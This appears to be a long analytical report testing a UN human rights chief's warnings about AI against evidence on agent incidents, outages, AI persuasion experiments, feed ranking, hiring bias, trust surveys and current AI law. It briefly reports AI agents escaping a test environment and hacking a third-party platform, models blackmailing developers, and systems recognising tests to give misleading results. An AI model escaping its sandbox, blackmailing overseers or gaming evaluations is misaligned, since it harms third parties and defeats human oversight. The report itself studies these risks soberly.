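Türk also warned that AI might shut down services "on its own". His office cites a July 2026 incident in which AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped OpenAI's test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident and that 15 state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved. According to Farge, Türk's spokeswoman spoke of "dangerous agent-training behaviours" and said the incident suggested that the abilities of leading AI systems were advancing faster than the safeguards.

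The incident is strong evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents and that a third party can be harmed as a result. It is weaker evidence about the risk to power stations or hospitals, because neither news report describes the loss of an essential service. Shutting down a water supply would take several further steps, such as getting access to the equipment that runs the pumps and preventing staff from operating them by hand.

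### How the cases compare with Türk's warning

None of these cases comes near the scale Türk describes. The sanctions first affected one prosecutor's account and later an organisation with about 900 staff. The October outage affected far more people, but it lasted less than a day and did not cut off anyone's water or heating.

An accident in July 2024 came closer to depriving a whole country of essential services. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some American emergency call centres had trouble taking calls. No whole country lost its essential services, and most organisations were working again within days. CrowdStrike is not one of the five hyperscalers and was little known outside the industry, so a list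 of the largest owners would have omitted the company that caused the most disruption.

These cases show that services can be withdrawn or fail, but not how often this happens. Nobody keeps a public register of the customers that cloud companies and AI developers have dropped, and laws requiring companies to report serious incidents are mostly too new to fill the gap. A small business that loses its account rarely gets into the news, so withdrawals are probably more common than the famous cases suggest. Outages, by contrast, seem more common than they are, because the news covers major failures but not the days when services work normally.

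Most of the services lost in these cases were email, storage and databases, not AI models. Türk's forecast therefore also depends on utilities, hospitals and banks giving AI models work that their staff cannot quickly take back. If they do, a deliberate shutdown could last much longer than an accidental one. Amazon had every reason to end its outage because it was losing money and reputation every hour, but a government that wants to cripple a court has no such reason to restore service.

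## Experiments and surveys on influence, bias and trust

Türk also warned of harms that are harder to notice than the loss of an email account or a banking app: "subtle, insidious" distortion of public debate, industrial-scale injustice from biased algorithms, and a growing deficit of trust. Researchers have tested the first two claims with experiments that randomly assign people or job applications to different treatments, so any difference in the results most likely comes from the treatment. The evidence on trust comes mostly from surveys, which are weaker because what people tell pollsters often differs from what they do.

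### Political conversations with AI models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI and political opinion. The researchers collected nearly 77,000 responses from British adults on 707 political issues. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. Afterwards people rated the statement again, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

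The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. When they contacted some participants again a month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Lin and colleagues found smaller effects when they tested opinions about candidates in a real election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Support for the model's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that this was "not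 a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. People probably hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on most policies. The same team found a shift of more than ten points when it tested opinions in Massachusetts on legalising psychedelic drugs.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI models with a campaign video. A conversation with a model raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised it by 13.5 points. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the video lasted no more than a minute and a typical conversation contained about 600 words from the model. The researchers also measured opinions immediately afterwards, when any effect is likely to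 be largest.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did, whereas all the studies above measured what they thought. Two experiments with 14,779 British adults tested whether conversations with AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

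The models that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The researchers found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it. An AI campaign could therefore affect politics by getting one side's supporters to act, without changing anyone's opinion, and a study that measured only opinions would not detect this.

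### What developers can change

Developers' choices clearly affected how persuasive a model was. After a model's main training, its developer adjusts how it responds, a stage known as post-training. The British experiments included two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different post-training. The newer one moved opinion by about 12 points and the older one by about 9. By comparison, the researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

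They also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, then had the chatbot write at least 12 possible replies each time and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Anyone with modest resources could do something similar, so the use of AI for persuasion is probably not limited to a few large companies, although those companies have far more users to persuade.

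Giving a model personal details such as someone's age, party and stated reasons added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, a smaller difference than many people fear. Telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better, adding about 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

The extra facts were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. In a separate test, the researchers told a model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A company could therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally by training its model to be persuasive.

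Factual instructions may not work for every model. Chen and colleagues found that the same instructions helped some models slightly but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 percentage points to 13. On immigration, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 moved opinion by 22 points and xAI's Grok 4 by 19. Both did better than the video, so in this test having a conversation mattered more than which developer's model people talked to.

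### Why the effects shrink in ordinary life

The participants in these studies were paid and had agreed to talk about politics. In Lin's experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Outside studies, people mostly ask chatbots about other things. Anthropic analysed American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, several weeks before the midterm elections, and found that only about 0.5% concerned elections or voting.

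Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot's owner secretly gives it a political aim. They built a chatbot with features much like ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters in three American states. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used a normal chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

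Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated one survey question as a referendum, the hidden campaign would have shifted 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

The study's figures help explain the tenfold difference. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of hearing the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. If the campaign affected only people who heard the argument, its effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of five arises because people who heard the argument changed their minds much less than those who had the open conversation.

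One likely reason is that the hidden arguments were short. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Another is that people had time to forget. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while some participants had last heard a hidden argument weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect had faded as much in a month as the effects in the British study did, about 0.14 standard deviations would have remained, still twice the hidden campaign's effect on the people it reached. Forgetting therefore probably explains only part of the difference.

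The chatbot had more opportunities to argue than it would in real life. The researchers chose basic income because it comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, only a third of the group had heard the argument after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions about the economy to everyone's home page, and by the end 60% had heard it.

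A determined company could do more than the researchers, who only gave their chatbot fairly restrained written instructions. It could use post-training to make a model more persuasive or change how it treats many political subjects at once. But a stronger campaign would be easier to notice. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon reported it. Even the researchers' restrained campaign made people slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them.

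A small effect could still matter in a close election. If 20 million voters used the same chatbot, a 1% shift would be 200,000 votes. But the margin of error on that 1% runs from 3.7% in the intended direction to 1.6% in the opposite direction, so the true effect could be zero. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a company could secretly move public opinion by ten or twenty points, but it can't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close race.

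### Changing the order of posts on X

Political posts are already in people's social media feeds, and an algorithm decides which posts people see first and which they may never see. Three field experiments tested how much this ranking matters. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with one that shows the newest posts from accounts a person follows. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used browser extensions to rearrange people's feeds without the companies' help.

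| Experiment | Participants | Treatment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about 7 weeks in 2023 | Turning the algorithm on moved political views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction; turning it off had no clear effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | Hostile political posts on X moved down or up for a week in 2024 | Feelings towards the other party became 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder on a 100-degree scale |
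| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Five alternative rankings on X, Facebook and Reddit for up to six months in 2024–25 | The gap between feelings towards one's own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees |

In the 2023 experiment, 25% of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Those who switched were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (41% compared with 33%). Switching did not measurably change which party people supported or how they felt about the other side. These results come from only about 1,200 people, since most participants had been using the algorithmic feed from the start.

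Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow partly explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Those users would keep seeing the activists' posts if they later went back to the chronological feed. This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed. The explanation is incomplete, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

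None of this proves that Elon Musk, who controls X, wanted the algorithm to favour conservatives. The experiment took place about a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already prioritised right-wing posts before he bought the company. The algorithm may just favour whatever gets a reaction, since the posts it chose had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. News organisations' posts made up 11% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 27% of the chronological one. An owner can affect politics without intending to, through the choice of what the algorithm should maximise.

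The other two experiments show that deliberately changing the ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents. Piccardi and colleagues used an AI model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. Moving these posts in the ranking changed people's feelings towards the other party by about as much as three years of the long-term trend in American politics. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading their feeds, but the researchers could no longer detect those changes in a survey after the experiment. They did not check whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

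Stray and colleagues ran their changes for much longer and still found only a small effect. Some of their rankings promoted posts that might appeal to both sides, and others added reliable news, among other changes. The researchers found no effect on people's well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose slightly. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used these sites on their phones were less exposed to the changes. A company that changed the ranking for everyone might have a larger effect, partly because people would write different posts.

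Türk's phrase "subtle, insidious" suits these results better than those of the chatbot experiments. About three-quarters of participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues noticed no change in their experience of X. But "distort" is a stronger claim, because it implies a neutral order of posts to compare with. A chronological feed is simple and predictable, but it favours people who post often.

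### Tests of AI in hiring

Economists test for discrimination by sending employers pairs of job applications that differ only in the name. In a 2004 American test, applications with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Researchers can now run such tests on AI models on a much larger scale. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each model 24,024 pairs of résumés, one from a Black applicant and one from a White applicant, and compared how often the model recommended a callback for each group.

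A test of this size can detect very small differences. If a model gave the two applicants different answers in 5% of pairs, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 0.3 percentage points. No human recruiter could judge 48,000 résumés under identical conditions, so discrimination by an AI model may be easier to prove than discrimination by a person.

The results so far conflict. One test of a system that searches for suitable résumés found that it favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons and put Black men at the greatest disadvantage. Another study, with more than 750,000 requests for hiring and salary recommendations, found that models favoured White women's names. But Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable bias when they changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain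 Management?* (2026) reports that none of the 36 comparisons they had planned in advance was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask the question. Vohra and Ravikiran found that asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them one at a time changed the results about as much as changing an applicant's apparent race or sex. A ranking forces a model to choose between two equally good applicants, so even a tiny preference can decide nearly every comparison. The 85% figure therefore doesn't mean that White applicants were 85% more likely to get a job.

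Models can also favour applicants for reasons unrelated to race or sex. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models favoured résumés they had written over those written by people or other models, even when the quality was the same. The bias against résumés written by people ranged from 67% to 82% across the main models. An applicant who uses the same model as the employer might have an advantage over one who writes the application alone.

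### Whether people correct a biased recommendation

Companies often say that a person makes the final decision. Wilson and colleagues tested this safeguard by asking 528 people to screen résumés with a simulated AI that preferred applicants of a particular race. Participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was only moderate, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They had less at stake than real recruiters, who have to work with the people they choose, but real recruiters may have less time for each application.

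*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) is more encouraging about human judgement. It compared how recruiters, AI matching and the two combined found candidates on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' own lists were fairer to women and men than the AI's, and became fairer when recruiters put more effort into them. Both studies could be right if people choose reasonably fairly when they search for themselves but rely too much on an AI's list when given one. In that case, a person's final approval of the AI's list would offer applicants little protection.

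### What changes when a million people apply

Suppose a million people apply for jobs through one system, half from group A and half from group B, and the two groups are equally qualified. The system recommends 10% of group A for interview but only 9% of group B. That makes 50,000 people from group A and 45,000 from group B, so with a gap of one percentage point, group B gets 5,000 fewer interviews. With a gap of 0.3 points, close to the smallest that the large résumé test could detect, it would still get 1,500 fewer. If recruiters followed the system 90% of the time and otherwise treated both groups equally, the one-point gap would shrink only to 0.9 points, or 4,500 interviews.

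The same total could come from thousands of human recruiters who each had a slight bias, but with one shared system, the same applicants may be rejected by every employer. For example, someone from group B might apply for 20 similar jobs, with a 9% chance of an interview each time. If the 20 employers decide independently, the chance of at least one interview is 1 − 0.91^20, or about 85%. If all 20 use a system that gives the same answer every time, the chance is only 9%. For someone from group A, the figures are 88% and 10%.

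In this example, having one system make every decision hurts both groups far more than the bias hurts group B. Real hiring falls between the two extremes, because jobs differ and employers can adjust the system to their needs. Still, the calculation supports Türk's phrase "industrial scale", which a study of average bias would not. Türk did not mention an advantage of a shared system, which is that its developer can correct a fault for every employer at once, whereas retraining thousands of recruiters would take years. But someone has to look for the fault first, and applicants who never get an interview seldom find out why.

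### Trust in AI companies and acceptance of risk

The best evidence on trust comes from a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted before Türk's speech. In it, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Majorities of both groups also worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much.

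Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. This gap makes the two groups' agreement on companies and regulation more striking, since the experts can't have wanted stricter rules simply because they disliked the technology.

Surveys on catastrophic risk are harder to interpret. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. When they asked other researchers how likely the same outcome was as a result of humans losing control of AI, the median was 10%. The second question covers only one way the outcome could happen, so its median should have been lower. The respondents evidently didn't have precise probabilities in mind, and a small change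 in wording can double the median answer.

These answers also estimate the risk, whereas Türk asked who decides whether to take it. A 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, came closer to asking this. Of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. The question did not mention what people might lose by waiting, such as new medicines, and support for a delay might fall if it did. But even with a large error, few people would favour the fastest option.

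Distrust can protect people from the influence Türk fears, but it can also keep them from learning something true. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of messages. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased, so their distrust made them less likely to accept the consensus view of economists.

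People may object to AI persuasion even when it is disclosed. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that either a human campaigner or "an AI campaign chatbot" contacted them about a political issue. It reports one penalty for trying to persuade people and another for using AI. Campaigns might therefore lose some goodwill if they tell voters they use chatbots, which gives them a reason not to.

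### Distrust and use

People often use AI despite distrusting it. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, trust had fallen while use had grown.

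The basic-income experiment found a similar mismatch. People whose chatbot secretly argued with them said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else. This is weak evidence of what they would have done by choice, because the researchers paid them to keep using it. Outside the experiment, many people have other reasons to use AI from a company they distrust. Their employer may require it, or it may save them time. People who report low trust in a survey may therefore keep using AI, and their use doesn't prove that they consent to how companies run it.

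Türk said that some young people already go offline to regain control of their lives. Data on social media use offer some support for this. The Financial Times analysed surveys by the research company GWI and reported in 2025 that daily time on social media had fallen by almost 10% since 2022, with the largest falls among teenagers and people in their twenties. The average was still high, at about two hours and 20 minutes a day, and there was no fall in North America.

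People can spend less time on social media without spending less time online. In a Pew survey from autumn 2025, about four in ten American teenagers said they were online almost constantly, compared with 24% a decade earlier. Nearly two-thirds used AI chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. Some young people are surely cutting back, perhaps for the reason Türk gives, but these surveys show no general move offline and no rejection of AI by the young.

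## Laws, treaties and company rules that already apply to AI

AI developers already face laws in some places, although Türk told the RightsX summit that there were "no common rules to pace or steer AI development". The European Union and China have binding rules for AI, California has a law for frontier developers, and human rights treaties covered governments' use of computers long before ChatGPT. In July, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türk himself reminded a meeting in Geneva that international human rights law "constitutes a binding legal framework" that protects data and forbids discrimination.

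His claim makes more sense if "common" means shared by the countries where the leading developers work, and "pace or steer" means deciding how fast AI advances and in what direction. The table lists the main instruments as of early December 2026. In the last column, "use" means what people do with AI and "capability" means what a model can do.

| Instrument | Who must follow it | Binding? | Who enforces it | What it reaches |
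|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that sell AI in the EU, and organisations that use it there | Yes, but some duties start only in 2027 and 2028 | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities | Use and capability |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | Not yet in force | A conference of those states, without power to fine | Mainly use |
| China's measures on generative AI | Companies that offer it to the public in China | Yes | Cyberspace Administration of China | Use, and the timing of public releases |
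| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Yes | State attorney general | Capability, through disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | From 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | Capability, through disclosure |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From the start of 2027 | State authorities | Capability, through disclosure and audits |
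| US Executive Order 14409 | Frontier developers that volunteer | No | Nobody | Capability, with up to 30 days' early access for the government |
| Human rights treaties | States that have ratified them | Yes | National courts, and UN committees that can only recommend | Use |
| Companies' safety frameworks | The company that wrote them | Only where a law such as California's requires it | The company itself, and California's attorney general | Capability, and sometimes the timing of releases |

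None of these instruments limits how much of the industry one company may own or how fast AI may be developed, although a few can delay the release of a model. Competition law governs concentration of ownership, and American judges have so far applied it to Google without breaking up the company.

### The EU's AI Act and its delays

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It sets heavier duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

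In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties for AI used in employment, education, policing and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Industry and several governments had complained that the technical standards weren't ready, so companies would have had to show that they met unfinished standards. That is a reasonable ground for delay, but the delay leaves job applicants without the Act's protection against biased hiring systems for another 16 months. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, although governments can do more harm with AI than most employers can.

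Other parts of the Act are in force, including two new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material. A developer that never intended such images still breaks the bans if the images were a foreseeable result of its design and it failed to take adequate precautions.

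The Act's bans cover only how people apply AI, as The Next Web points out, but its rules for general-purpose models also deal with what a system is capable of. If training a model took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw the model from the EU market. These powers are only four months old, so there is hardly any record to judge them by. The Act also doesn't limit how fast a developer that complies can train its next model.

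### A treaty that only the EU has ratified

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires states to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories in late October 2026. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China.

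A state that signs a treaty is not bound to carry it out until it ratifies it. Only the EU had ratified this treaty, in May 2026, after the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. It takes effect a little over three months after meeting that requirement. Even if four more signatories had ratified it in the first week of December, it could not have entered into force before April 2027.

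The treaty also lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's principles to them, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The EU intends to apply the principles through the AI Act, so companies selling AI there will face few new duties.

### National and state rules in China and America

China has the most direct control over releases. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie to everyone only after getting approval. The measures exempt research and products not offered to the Chinese public, so they affect when people can use a model but not how quickly a company develops it. They also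 require the output to uphold "core socialist values". A common rule modelled on China's might therefore slow some releases but greatly restrict free expression.

Some American states require large AI developers to disclose how they manage risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. Illinois goes furthest, with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will be required from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published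 by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026.

The state laws are more limited than they may seem. California lets the company decide what goes in the framework and change it later if it publishes its reasons. The definition of a critical incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in by AI agents that hurts nobody may fall outside it. California's fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in that much in about 18 minutes, and the EU could fine it $900 million.

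US federal AI policy relies on voluntary cooperation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Yet within a month the government put a hold on the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, which Kerry called an "embargo". Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.2, by November.

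The Fable 5 hold is evidence both against and for Türk's claim. One government controlled the pace of one company's product, so frontier developers are not beyond government control. But the decision covered only a single developer, and countries that had counted on using the model had no part in it. Several of them later wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues.

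### What human rights law requires of governments

Türk's office, OHCHR, set out the existing law in a report on 18 June 2026. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the report starts from three duties that states already have. They must respect human rights when they use AI, protect people from abuse by companies, and take steps to fulfil people's rights. A government that lets a faulty system cut off someone's welfare payments is responsible for the result, even if it bought the system from a private company.

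Only the duty to protect reaches AI companies, and only through national law. OHCHR argues that states must regulate the whole supply chain, including data brokers and infrastructure owners. In riskier areas, such as policing, border control, welfare and the military, it says supervisors should be able to demand independent audits. If the risks cannot be reduced enough, it recommends that governments refrain from using a system or ban the use altogether. It also wants public registers of the AI systems governments use, and a right for people to challenge decisions made with their help.

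OHCHR pays particular attention to harms that human rights law handles poorly. Courts usually hear one person's claim about a specific injury, but an AI system may put a group at a slight disadvantage that no single member can prove. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre notes that OHCHR therefore wants due diligence to cover group-based and cumulative harms, and wants states to limit the trade-secret claims that companies use to keep evidence out of court.

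These recommendations are OHCHR's reading of the law, and no state has to accept them. The treaties themselves are binding on the states that ratify them, but the United States and China, which host most of the world's AI chips, have not both ratified either of the two main human rights treaties. Of the two, the United States has ratified only the UN covenant on civil and political rights, and China has ratified only the one on economic and social rights. A treaty that forbids discrimination or arbitrary surveillance also does not limit how powerful a model may be or how soon a company may build the next one.

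### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every member state and to companies, academics and campaigners.

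The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report at the start of July. It concluded that AI's abilities were improving faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them, and that only "a handful of actors" had trained frontier models. Türk may have found support for his own phrase there. The panel found dozens of governance instruments already in use, but said that they were fragmented and that their effectiveness was rarely measured. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

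The panel says most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. If such a country agreed to "common rules", such as a treaty limiting dangerous models, it would have to rely on another country, or a company, to tell it which models were dangerous.

The panel may describe evidence but not prescribe policy, and its co-chairs refused to recommend any because they thought doing so would politicise their work. This makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but it leaves policy decisions to the Dialogue, which has no power to make them. Aneja and Gupta (2026) note in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Dialogue's designers meant it as a space "to deliberate".

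The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It ended with a non-binding summary by the two chairs. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments fear being left without AI more than they fear AI itself, which makes it harder to agree to slow AI down. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed economic growth.

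The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News, but the Dialogue's second session is not until May 2027 in New York, and its mandate covers no later sessions. Ziegler (2026) notes in *The impact of AI on human rights* that the Human Rights Council also spent much of its autumn session on AI. The Council cannot bind states either.

China is building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries had agreed by July to establish it. Experts at a meeting held by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and some thought it was mostly for show. The experts also doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on narrower problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model.

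### Red lines and independent verification

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding limits and an independent body to enforce them. A year later, The Next Web reported that no such agreement existed. In November Türk was still complaining that there were no common rules. Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline, because no meeting that might produce an agreement was due before it.

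Proposed red lines for AI differ in what they would restrict. UN experts on business and human rights have called for limits on uses such as mass surveillance and predictive policing, according to ReliefWeb, and the EU's bans also apply to particular uses. Türk draws the line at systems that are "too powerful" because they escape their test environment or blackmail their developers.

His definition would be hard to turn into a rule. Whether a model escapes depends on how well its developer built the test environment, so a mediocre model at a careless company might cross the line while a far more capable one at a secure company did not. Blackmail depends more on how a model tends to behave than on how powerful it is, and it may appear in one test but not in a slightly different one. The panel also warns that leading systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and can produce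 misleading results. A workable red line would need a precise threshold, a test that models can't easily game and an agreed consequence for crossing it.

Company frameworks come closest to setting red lines. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help with making biological weapons, and have promised stronger safeguards before they release a model with those abilities. The panel noted that leading developers had already begun to restrict models that exceeded the developers' own thresholds. So red lines are technically possible, at least for some risks. But each company chose its own and can move them, usually under pressure from competitors.

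Independent verification is a little further along than red lines. The EU's AI Office can test models without their developers' consent, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. A US federal centre for AI standards has voluntary agreements with five developers to evaluate their models before release. Outside those arrangements, others mostly have to take a company's word about its own safety tests. Participants at the Brookings meeting generally wanted independent evaluators beyond the government institutes, and several thought that assessment should be continuous. Testing before release can't find problems that appear only in use, though by the time later tests find them, the model may already have harmed people.

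### Investigations and lawsuits

Türk also claimed that AI companies face virtually no checks or accountability. An inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is some evidence against this. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could be costly and might force changes to its models.

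The FTC didn't need a new AI law for this, because it has long had the power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It can do more than fine companies. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition algorithms it had built with users' pictures. If the FTC could prove that a frontier developer had misled customers about safety, it might seek a similar order.

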